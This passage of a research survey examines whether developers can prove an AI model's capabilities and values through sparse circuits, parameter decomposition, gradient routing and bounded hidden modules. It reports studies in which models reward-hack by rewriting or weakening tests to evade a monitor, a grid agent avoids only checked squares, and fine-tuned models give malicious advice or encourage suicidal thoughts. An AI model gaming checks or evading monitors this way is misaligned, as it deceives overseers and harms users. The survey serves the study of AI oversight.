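| Dense model of children's stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small dense general model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, especially for the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter of which passed the stricter test. But even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable short description. The rules describe only when a weight matters. An auditor would also want to know what the weight does in those cases.

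### Finding circuits in ordinary models

A developer with a finished dense model would rather explain that model than train a sparse one in its place. Gao and colleagues tried this with *bridges*, which translate activations between a dense model and a sparse one trained to imitate it. In one experiment, they changed the sparse model's record of the quote type from double to single and translated the change back. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary. An auditor using this method would inspect a circuit in the sparse model, so they would also need evidence that the sparse model imitates the dense one accurately.

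Yan and colleagues work from the dense model's own weights. Their method, sparse weight decomposition, approximates each weight matrix W as a product of two matrices:

W ≈ A × B

where most of the numbers in A and B are zero. This creates a set of intermediate units, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The researchers can then rank the units by their effect on a task and keep the best ones as a circuit.

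On one matrix in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, the method reached the same accuracy with a few thousand tokens of text as other methods did with about a million. It also needed fewer connections to achieve the same sufficiency and necessity. These advantages held on one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a far larger model.

Replacing a whole network is harder because the errors accumulate. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, the loss was 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero numbers reduced it to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of their sparse model trained from scratch. The whole process used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the sparse model. However, the fine-tuning trained the replacement only to predict text well, not to work in the same way as the original. A developer that disclosed a circuit from the fine-tuned version might therefore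 be describing a mechanism that its product does not use.

### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition also splits the weights of a dense model into simpler pieces, but each piece is meant to correspond to something the original network does. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, each of which detects one pattern in its input and adds one pattern to its output. A second network estimates which pieces matter for each token.

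It is hard to tell whether a piece matters. Suppose two pieces have opposite effects on the output that cancel out. Removing both changes nothing, so a simple test would lead us to class both as unimportant, although removing either one alone would change the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that the model's output stay the same when the supposedly unimportant pieces are removed in any combination. They can't try every combination, so they train against random ones and ones that an algorithm has chosen to disrupt the output most. An auditor who suspects a developer of hiding something would want this kind of test.

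Applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, the method produced about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205 for any token. Many had recognisable roles. For example, one responded to the word "it" and another to words such as "and" and "or". Most pieces in the attention blocks spread over several heads, so a developer that disclosed a single head would reveal only part of a mechanism.

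The decomposition is far from complete. With only the important pieces active, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original had reached after 8–12% of its training. The decomposition also withstood only a limited attack. After the algorithm had spent 20 steps looking for a damaging combination, the model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.8, on a scale where 0 means no change. After 160 steps, they differed by 25. The researchers argue that complete resistance may not be desirable, but an auditor could not treat the unimportant pieces as harmless on this evidence.

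The method also works poorly on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) compared it with a new one that ties each piece of a weight matrix to a recognisable pattern in the model's activations. For each piece, a language model had to pick out the one text in five that did not activate the piece. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. On one matrix from Google's Gemma-2-2B, the new method scored 62% and the older one 20%. On one from Qwen-3-8B, the scores were 57% and 22%.

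Removing selected pieces from the Qwen matrix also had a more precise effect with the new method. The change was 6.7 times as concentrated on the intended pattern as when the researchers removed random pieces, while the older method did no better than random removal. However, Cao and colleagues left out the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, because including it gave mixed or worse results. Their pieces are easier to understand, but an auditor would have less assurance that the rest of the matrix is irrelevant.

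### The cost of complete explanations

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. By comparison, isolating biology slowed training by about 6% in the experiment by Shilov and colleagues. Better software could reduce the extra compute that sparse models need, but Gao and colleagues think much of it is unavoidable. AI chips are fast because they process dense blocks of numbers, and scattered weights break up those blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply dense blocks can do about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion.

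Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. They have not managed to scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. Complex behaviour in a larger model would probably involve enormous circuits, which people might need other AI systems to interpret. They acknowledge that some abilities may have no simple description. A developer might therefore be able to show a rival how its model closes brackets, but not how it breaks into software.

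Interpretability teams at two leading developers have turned away from seeking complete explanations of models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve more directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to break models into interpretable components and fully explain how they interact. The Anthropic team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

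Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the output may miss signs of trouble. Investigators also need to explain particular incidents, such as an AI system attacking real computers. To do that, they often have to find out what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Tools for these purposes can be useful without accounting for every weight, but an auditor can independently verify less with them than with a circuit.

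Gao and colleagues suggest a more limited use of sparse circuits that would cost less. A developer could train a sparse model to imitate a dense one only on a narrow range of inputs, such as those involving refusal or deception, and use the resulting circuits in its argument that the dense model is safe. So far, they have tested their bridges only on simple choices between two continuations of a line of code.

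## Why values are harder to disclose than capabilities

A developer may want to prove something about a model's values as well as its knowledge and skills. In the running example, it might assure its rival that the model will not attack the rival's computers. The testable part of such a claim is a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way across situations. Dispositions are harder to prove than capabilities, partly because of what claims about dispositions mean and partly because of how networks store dispositions.

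### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | Meaning | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a capability | It succeeds on at least one input | One example |
| The model lacks a capability | No elicitation within an agreed budget makes it succeed | A search up to that budget |
| The model has a disposition | It acts in a certain way on every input of some class | A check of every input in the class |
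| The model lacks a disposition | It acts otherwise on at least one input of the class | One counterexample |

In the running example, one break-in would prove the tier 5 claim, and checking the virology claim requires a search only up to the agreed amount of fine-tuning.

Suppose the developer also says that the model refuses every request to break into a computer without the owner's permission. A single lapse would refute this claim, but testing cannot prove it, because such requests can be written in any language, come at the end of a very long conversation, or be hidden in a document that the model reads for some other purpose.

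It is easy to prove that a model lacks a disposition to do something every time. For example, one honest answer proves that a model does not always deceive, but people rarely want to know this. A regulator who asks for a model with no tendency to deceive usually means one that never deceives in some class of situations, which is a claim about every input in that class.

The auditor could settle for showing that lapses are rare. A model that breaks the rule on 0.3% of requests has about a 5% chance of passing all of 1,000 random tests, since 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. A perfect score therefore supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If users made a million such requests a day, that would still allow almost 3,000 daily failures. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real requests and that the model behaves the same when it is being tested.

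A budget is less useful here than it is for virology, where it represents what a determined adversary could spend. A disposition can fail without an adversary, when an ordinary user happens to type the wrong thing.

An auditor might not need to test every request if they could inspect the network, find the component that makes the model refuse, and confirm that it governs all requests. This would require the disposition to refuse to be in an identifiable part of the network.

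### Explicit goals and single directions

The simplest case would be an agent with an explicit utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, which always chooses the action with the highest expected score. For a country bargaining over territory, the formula might be

utility = share of territory − c × (1 if there is a war, 0 if not)

In the earlier war example, c was 0.1 for both countries. Clifton asks how feasible it would be to prove how much an agent values conflict relative to peace, and uses an explicit utility function as an example. In this toy case, the developer could reveal c and keep the agent's military planning secret. The proof would cover every situation because the agent always applies the same formula, but the auditor would still have to trust the rest of the agent to recognise a war.

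Language models have no such formula. The nearest equivalent may be a direction in activation space, which is a fixed pattern of numbers in the residual stream that goes with a trait:

direction = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Researchers can measure how far a model's activations point in this direction. They can also add a multiple of the direction to the activations to make the trait stronger or weaker, which they call steering.

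*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) recorded the activations of three open-weight models as they played 275 roles. The activations varied most between fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, and roles such as reviewer and consultant. The models' default helpful-assistant character was close to the reviewer and consultant end. Steering the models away from the assistant character made them more willing to adopt other identities.

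The researchers also tried capping, which keeps the activations within a normal range along this axis. It reduced harmful and bizarre responses without making the models less capable. A cap is easy to disclose because it consists of just a direction and a limit, and an auditor could confirm that it applies to every input. But the auditor wants a guarantee about the model's behavior, and a cap would guarantee only the range of its activations along this axis.

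*Persona Cartography* (2026) comes closest to putting traits in separate weights. It trained small adapters to strengthen or weaken each of five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In six models of 4 to 32 billion weights, increasing an adapter's strength changed its trait fairly steadily, and the combined effect of several adapters was roughly the sum of their separate effects. At moderate adapter strengths, the models did as well as before on capability tests.

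A developer could give an auditor the agreeableness adapter, but the adapter only adjusts the agreeableness the core already has. Switching it off leaves the core's own agreeableness in place, whereas switching off a virology module can remove much of what a model knows about virology. The core will have traits of its own. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the directions for traits such as "evil" and "sycophantic" change most in early training, long before a developer would add an adapter.

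### Training a behaviour into its own weights

Gradient routing is more direct because it can control where in a network a behaviour develops. Cloud and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for what it does. Their agent moved around a grid of 25 squares, one containing a diamond and another a ghost, and they wanted it to go to the diamond. However, the training process could check only in some episodes which of the two it had reached, and the agent could see which squares were subject to checks.

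The agent's network had two experts and a gate that mixed their outputs. When a check showed that the agent had reached the diamond, only the diamond expert learned from the episode, and the gate learned to favour that expert. The ghost expert learned in the same way when a check showed that the agent had reached the ghost. Episodes without a check trained the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers steered the agent using only the diamond expert.

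This worked to some extent even when checks covered only 1% of squares. At 5%, the agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many checks. Simply penalising the agent when a check found it at a ghost worked less well, because the agent learned to avoid ghosts subject to checks and seek out nearby ones that were not. An auditor who tested that agent only under supervision would therefore have certified it.

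The network had only 273,000 weights, and the two behaviours led to different squares. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if what remains after removal still behaves coherently, which is not always the case.

Ward and colleagues applied the idea to language models with a method called GRAFT. They trained Qwen3-8B on puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. The model returned its solution and the code that tested it, so it could cheat by rewriting the test, a kind of cheating called reward hacking. A monitor caught tests that the model had rewritten so that they always passed, but it missed subtler cheats, such as deleting the rule against using a number twice.

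The researchers added two adapters to the model. Attempts that the monitor flagged changed only the adapter the researchers planned to remove, and other attempts changed both. With both adapters on, the model rewrote the test to pass automatically on up to 38% of attempts. After the researchers removed the planned adapter, the model hardly cheated, and it solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles honestly than before training. When they penalised flagged attempts instead, the model gave up the obvious cheat and deleted the rule on about 26% of attempts. Anyone relying on the monitor would have concluded that the model was honest.

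However, the removed adapter did not contain a general disposition to cheat. On new programming problems in a similar format, the model cheated 40% of the time with the adapter on, compared with 12% for the original model. It often cheated by writing the expected answers into its code, which it had not been able to do in training. But in four of five variants that looked less like the training puzzles, the adapter made almost no difference to the cheating rate. With the adapter removed, the model still cheated on 10% of the new problems, about the same rate as the original model. A developer could use this result as evidence that the latest training had not made the model more dishonest, which is a much weaker claim than that the model does not cheat.

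In another experiment, Ward and colleagues tried to elicit a disposition instead of a capability. They trained Qwen3-32B on a mixture of honest and dishonest solutions to programming tasks, then told it to look for loopholes in 99 new tasks. The GRAFT version never cheated, while the untrained model and a version trained only on the honest solutions each cheated on about 30% of the tasks. The result is impressive, but it comes from one training run per method, and the researchers note that ignoring a user's instructions is not always desirable.

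### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model to behave badly in one subject can change its conduct in others, which should not happen if dispositions are modular. Betley and colleagues found this in 2025 when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not do this, nor did models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough to cause the change, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

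Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with about 6,000 examples of bad advice on a single subject. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. They looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into separate features. Of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest usually responded to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

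This feature could help an auditor, because a reading from inside the network can reveal a change in disposition before behavioural tests do. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already more active, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The test detected a problem only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

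But the experiment also shows why a developer could not disclose a model's values by opening only a "values module". If a few thousand examples of car advice can change what a model says about crime, any module might influence the model's values, including one trained for an unrelated purpose.

Later experiments have tested whether this kind of misalignment has a single location. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. They ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the model towards misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model:

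| Training data | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% |

Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect, so these heads matter. But over half of the medical model's misalignment remained, and the test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

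In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found several features that could each cause misalignment. Fine-tuning four open-weight models on subtly harmful advice made 17–35% of their answers misaligned. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned version of Google's Gemma 3 raised the figure to 62%, while random features had almost no effect. The three strongest features in the older Gemma 2 caused different kinds of misconduct. One made the model declare that everyone should worship it, and another made it give rigid moral instructions about gender. The features that caused the most misalignment were not always the best ones to suppress to correct it. An auditor who confirmed that one such feature was inactive could easily miss another.

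*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports experiments in which misalignment had a different direction for each subject, with no single "evilness" vector common to them all.

It is also unclear how stable these dispositions are. Wang and colleagues restored GPT-4o to almost normal behaviour with about 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice and at first found that about 40 examples of good advice made it behave well and resist further attempts to misalign it. However, the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. If the length of training answers can affect a disposition this much, a certificate could become outdated after a little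 routine fine-tuning.

### Values overlap with each other and with skills

Even without fine-tuning, values seem to share components. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, looked for attention heads associated with honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness. They trained a simple classifier on each head's output alone to distinguish, for example, true answers from false ones. In Qwen3-8B, fewer than 3% of heads gave an accuracy above 80% for any of these values, so the relevant information was fairly concentrated.

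They then suppressed the 15% of heads most associated with each value. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the honesty score from 0.61 to 0.14, compared with 0.41 when they suppressed random heads. But suppressing the heads for any one of the three values also affected the other two, because many heads served more than one. And in a smaller Llama model, suppressing random heads did more damage to harmlessness on one of the two tests than suppressing the harmlessness heads did.

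A model's moral judgement can affect how it judges unrelated things, such as grammar and prices. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, asked models to rate the grammar of sentences from −10 to 10. Qwen2.5-7B gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water. Several models also priced objects lower when they appeared in descriptions of harmful acts. Disrupting the direction for moral value made the grammar and price ratings more accurate. A developer that disclosed this direction as the model's moral sense would therefore also be disclosing part of how the model judges grammar and prices.

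Values are also harder to disclose because a model can play many characters. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a direction that measures how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, it is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but it becomes strong for phishing when the model plays an evil character. The direction reflects the preferences of whichever character the model is playing. Similarly, *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) reports that some neurons support both the values a model expresses by default and those a prompt tells it to adopt. An auditor who examined these neurons would learn how the model represents values without learning which values it will act on.

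The character can also change during a conversation. Lu and colleagues found that emotionally vulnerable users and questions about the model's own nature tended to move models away from the assistant character. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts, which an auditor who read only the first few replies would have missed. They conclude that training ties models only loosely to the assistant character.

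Finally, a disposition can be observed only when the model has the capabilities to act on it. The model in the running example will not break into anyone's computer while its cybersecurity module is off, whatever its values. The rival has to test it with the module on to find out whether it would refuse, so the developer must expose the model's most valuable skill, at least to queries, to prove that the model uses it responsibly. For the same reason, good behaviour in a weak model is poor evidence about a stronger successor, which will have opportunities to misbehave that the weak model never had.

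Clifton suggests that this problem may persist even among very advanced AI systems. Their willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that the other side could discover it only by simulating what they would do in many hypothetical situations. No single component would contain the answer, so the other side would need to run the whole system, perhaps inside a sealed box that reports only the result.

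### Publishing the intended values

Developers can easily disclose the values they want a model to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is "a detailed description of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior", and Anthropic uses it in training. OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec. Publishing such a document reveals no weights and does not require a modular network, but the model may not turn out as the developer intended. Emergent misalignment is an extreme example, in which a model trained on car advice may unexpectedly recommend robbing banks.

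Comparing these documents can also mislead readers about how models differ. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), an insider's essay on OpenAI's approach, attributes part of the apparent difference between OpenAI and Anthropic to what each chooses to publish. When its author gave ChatGPT and Claude the same prompts, the answers were more similar than different. One exception was that ChatGPT was willing to roast a short, balding computer science professor, as the Model Spec allows.

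An auditor can still use a published document to test claims about a model's disposition, because it states how the model should act in particular kinds of situation. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) took more than 100 such statements from developers' published guidelines, generated prompts to test them, and had the developers' own models judge the answers. It found gaps in consistency of up to 20% across 16 models from six developers. A developer cannot easily dismiss a bad result when its own model is the judge, but a good result is less convincing because the judge may share the tested model's blind spots.

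## Whether withheld components can change what disclosed ones show

An auditor who inspects one part of a model usually wants to draw a conclusion about the whole. Suppose the developer in the running example discloses the core and keeps the cybersecurity module secret. It also claims that the model refuses to break into computers without the owner's permission. Its argument would be:

1. The core refuses such requests.
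2. The model consists of the core and the cybersecurity module.
3. Therefore, the model refuses such requests.

The conclusion can be false even when both premises are true, and the closure condition exists to rule this out. In the design by Roland and colleagues, each active module adds its own numbers to the core's in every layer, so knowing only one of these terms is not enough to infer the sum.

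*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a similar result for groups of AI agents. Two agents may together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. The smallest example has three capabilities, one of which requires the other two. For instance, one agent might be able to find a flaw in a program and the other to write code that exploits it, but breaking in requires both skills.

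*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that no method of approving agents one at a time can always allow every safe pair and ban every dangerous one. If agents A1 and B2 are safe together, and so are A2 and B1, a regulator that wants to allow both pairs must approve all four agents. It then also allows A1 and B1 together, even if that pair is dangerous. The same reasoning applies to the parts of a single network.

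### How much a hidden part may do

The developer's argument works if something limits the hidden part's influence. A language model gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Suppose the disclosed part prefers one token by a margin m, and the hidden part can change each logit by at most B. At worst, the hidden part lowers the preferred token's logit by B and raises the runner-up's by B, so

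new margin ≥ m − 2B

and the preferred token stays ahead whenever 2B is less than m.

For example, the core might give a logit of 3.0 to a token that begins a refusal and 1.0 to a token that begins to comply, a margin of 2.0. If B is 0.8, the worst possible result is 2.2 against 1.8, and the model still refuses. If B is 1.2, the result could be 1.8 against 2.2, and the model would then comply.

This rule assumes the model always picks the highest-scoring token, but models often pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. If these were the only two tokens, the core alone would comply about 12% of the time. With a hidden part limited to 0.8, the model could comply 40% of the time, even though refusal would still score higher.

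The limit becomes much stricter if the hidden part acts earlier in the network, because later layers can magnify its effect. Suppose it acts 20 layers before the end, and each layer can stretch a difference by a factor of up to 1.5. Together they can stretch it by

1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300

To keep the change in each logit below 1.0, the hidden part's contribution must stay below 1 ÷ 3,300, or about 0.0003.

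A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how engineers use it to certify that small changes to an image cannot alter a classifier's answer. If they measure a change by its largest single number, the permitted change is the margin divided by twice the Lipschitz constant, which is the same rule.

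### Why worst-case limits are too loose

Multiplying the layers' factors assumes that every layer stretches the disturbance as much as it can. That would require the disturbance to leave each layer in exactly the direction that the next one magnifies most, which is unlikely in practice. Brau and colleagues call the resulting estimate "overly pessimistic". Ordinary attention blocks have no finite Lipschitz constant, because the input determines both the information they move and how much of it they move. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified against changes as large as those older image networks can withstand.

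Each block's output is added to the residual stream, so even a block that does not enlarge the difference between two inputs can double that difference in the stream. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, replaced this sum with a weighted average, modified the attention blocks and limited the weights throughout training. A model with 145 million weights, guaranteed to enlarge differences by a factor of at most 10, predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let this limit rise to 10²⁶⁴.

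The actual network was far from this worst case. On a sample of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, while the ordinary model's was 148,480. But under a limit based on the guaranteed factor, a hidden module could contribute almost nothing.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) faced a similar difficulty with a much simpler network. They trained one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers and tried to prove how accurate the transformers were. In their shorter proofs, they used an explanation of how the network works and assumed the worst about everything the explanation left out. An auditor would likewise have to assume the worst about a hidden module.

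Trying every possible input proved 99.9% accuracy but took about 140 trillion operations. A proof that split the network into three paths took about 34 million operations and proved 95%. Proofs that relied more heavily on the explanation took about 2 million and proved 70% at best. The unexplained parts did little harm in practice, but the researchers did not know how the effects of these parts combined, so they had to assume the worst combination.

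An auditor can get a tighter result by checking what the rest of a particular network does. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026) call a circuit "patching-robust" if its output stays close to the full model's for all activations that the rest of the network can produce on inputs in a stated range. To test this, they give a verification program two copies of the network. One copy processes the varying input and passes the activations from outside the circuit to the other copy, where the circuit has to give nearly the same answer as the full model.

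Circuits that the researchers found in the usual way, by freezing everything else at zero or at its average, passed only 33–63% of the time. When they used the verifier to check each deletion, the resulting circuits always passed and were about the same size. Finding one this way took 3 to 90 minutes, compared with less than a second for the usual method.

This is the closure condition in a form that a computer can check, but so far only for small image classifiers. The verifier also needs the weights of the whole network, so the developer would have to run the verifier or give the auditor access to the weights. The result covers only the hidden part that the verifier examined, so someone has to repeat the check if the developer retrains that part.

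### Running the model without the hidden module

A developer can avoid all these calculations by removing the hidden module from the system that the auditor tests, so that nothing hidden is left to overturn the result. This works for the virology claim because the developer can sell the model without its virology module, provided it can also prove that the module was absent when customers used the model. But if customers are paying for the cybersecurity module, removing it for the test doesn't help with the refusal claim, since the auditor would learn nothing about how the model behaves with that module on.

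Removing part of an ordinary network can also change what the other parts do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation, although imperfect, for many individual attention heads.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied a well-known example in GPT-2 Small. The model reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and has to supply "Mary". Three attention heads play a large part in producing the name. The correct name normally leads by 2.57, and removing the three heads changes this by only 0.28 because eight backup heads take over. Removing both groups at once does 1.9 times the combined damage of removing each separately.

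An auditor could easily overlook the backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component when researchers examine each component separately in the intact model. They instead ablate every candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once without them, and look for candidates whose removal matters more the second time. This method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. To use it, an auditor would need access to every candidate, including any the developer wanted to keep secret.

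Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that backup components already oppose the main signal in the intact model, rather than switching on when something fails. On their account, removing the signal just stops this opposition. Suppose one component adds 3 to a margin and causes another to subtract 1. Removing the first takes away 3 but also stops the subtraction, so the margin falls by only 2.

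To test this, they had four models of 7–9 billion weights judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers weakened and reversed the signal from these neurons in steps instead of deleting it. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Components that the model's weights connected more closely to the main neurons also tended to respond more strongly, so it may be possible to predict compensation before removing anything.

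If Ahmad and colleagues are right, undisclosed components routinely work against disclosed ones, even when the developer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A developer that disclosed only the main neurons would make them seem more influential than they are.

A test of the reduced model is still valid when other components compensate for the removed one, because the auditor measures whatever ability remains. But compensation makes ablation a poor guide to what the removed component did. If a model still writes exploits after the developer switches off one component, that component may have been mainly responsible for the ability beforehand. This should be less of a problem for modules designed to be removable, since the core spends most of its training working without them.

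### Bounding the interface

When the hidden module has to stay on, the developer can limit what passes between it and the disclosed part. Engineers do this with assume–guarantee contracts. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) describes these as guarantees about a component's outputs that hold as long as its inputs meet certain assumptions.

In the refusal example, the module's contract could require that it change no logit by more than 0.8. The core's contract could guarantee a margin of at least 2.0 in favour of refusal whenever someone asks it to break into a computer without permission. Together, these terms ensure that refusal stays ahead. The auditor has to verify the core's margin, but a few lines of code can enforce the module's limit by capping larger changes at 0.8. The auditor can read that code without seeing the module.

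Such a contract also limits how useful the module can be. A module that cannot overturn the core's confident choices can help only where the core has low confidence, but a developer adds a cybersecurity module because the core is often wrong about cybersecurity.

Contracts also depend on information meaning the same thing on both sides of the interface. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends verifying components separately and then checking that each one's guarantees satisfy the next one's assumptions. But it warns that this is not enough if the interface doesn't preserve the meaning of the information. For instance, a hidden module in an early layer might alter a request to break into a computer so that the core processes it as routine maintenance. The core would then help with the break-in without violating its guarantee about break-ins.

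This kind of verification is at an early stage for systems that contain neural networks. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) proposes separate proofs about the network and the machine it controls, and identifies only one earlier attempt at this approach. It treats the network as a single component, whereas partial disclosure would need contracts between parts inside the network.

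It is easier to limit a hidden part that acts only on the final output. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, do this to prevent language models from copying protected text. They combine a safe model, which has learned only from openly licensed text, with a more capable model that may have memorised copyrighted books. For each token, they mix the two models' probabilities:

mixed probability ∝ (safe probability)^w × (risky probability)^(1−w)

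where w is between 0 and 1. A program chooses w so that the mixture stays as close as possible to the risky model without diverging from the safe one by more than a set budget. Unspent budget carries over to later tokens, and the budgets for all the tokens add up to a limit for the whole answer. The method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the risky and safe models, while preserving most of the risky model's fluency and accuracy. With a safe model of 1.8 billion weights and a risky one of 70 billion, generating text took about 1.1 times as long.

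An auditor could inspect the safe model and the mixing program and bound how likely the combined system's outputs are, even if the risky model stays secret. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) shows that if the combined system stays within k bits of the safe model, and the divergence doesn't vary much between answers, any given kind of output is at most about 2ᵏ times as likely as it would be from the safe model alone. With a limit of 10 bits, an output that the safe model produces once in a million answers could appear about once in a thousand.

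The guarantee weakens quickly as answers get longer. A budget of 0.05 bits per token allows 50 bits over 1,000 tokens, a factor of about 10¹⁵. The guarantee could still rule out a long copied passage, because the safe model would almost never produce one by chance, but not a short dangerous detail somewhere in the answer. He and colleagues suggest using the method wherever a trusted model has to restrain a more capable one, although their experiments concern copyright.

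*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a method for combining several models, only some of which need to be safe, into a system that can decline to answer. This method would suit an auditor who trusts some of the developer's models but cannot inspect them all.

### Testing the whole system

The developer can also let outsiders test the complete model but inspect only one part of it. The test is enough to support the claim to the rival, since one successful break-in proves the model has the skill, whatever the hidden parts contribute. Inspecting the flaw-finding component might help the rival understand how the model broke in, but it isn't needed for the proof.

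An auditor cannot test every request the refusal claim covers, but inspection can help them choose which ones to test. Gao and colleagues, for example, used the bracket-counting circuit to find model mistakes that an ordinary test might have missed. The auditor could look for requests that the core refuses only by a narrow margin and test the complete model on those, because a small effect from the hidden module would be enough to change the answer. However, this would miss a module that strongly affected only a few unusual requests. Even an inspector with full access to the model could, in principle, fail to detect planted behaviour.

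Test results also become outdated when the developer updates the hidden module, whereas a limit on the interface remains valid as long as the disclosed part and the code that enforces the limit stay the same. A developer that expects to retrain the hidden module every few weeks may therefore prefer to accept a limit on what the module can do rather than repeat the audit each time.

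## Whether disclosed components reveal what is withheld

A hidden module can change what a disclosed part shows, and a disclosed part can also give away what the developer meant to hide. Suppose the developer in the running example sends its rival the cybersecurity module and nothing else. The rival cannot run the module but can measure it. In the design by Roland and colleagues, a module has a piece in every layer, so counting the pieces gives the number of layers. Each piece takes its input from the residual stream, so the width of its matrices gives the length of the stream's lists of numbers. A common rule of thumb then estimates the size of the core:

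weights ≈ 12 × layers × width²

The public model that Shi and colleagues trained for FlexOlmo has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The rule gives 6.4 billion weights, and the model actually has 7 billion. The rival would also learn that the developer trains removable modules and how much of the network is reserved for each. But it could not work out from these dimensions how the developer chose its data or scheduled its training.

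### Why the core is the main difficulty

The core that a module needs is worth far more than the module. Roland and colleagues trained their network on about 400 times as much general text as text on any one special subject. Shi and colleagues trained their public model on a trillion tokens and each expert on 50 billion. A developer that hands over its core so that a rival can run one module therefore gives away most of what it paid for.

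A developer that has released the core has also weakened the protection of the modules it kept. A core like GRAM's learns something about every specialized subject, so fine-tuning it might bring out some of the withheld knowledge. And if a withheld module leaked later, anyone who already had the core could run that module immediately.

The developer has four options:

| What it discloses | What the recipient can check | What the developer gives up |
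|---|---|---|
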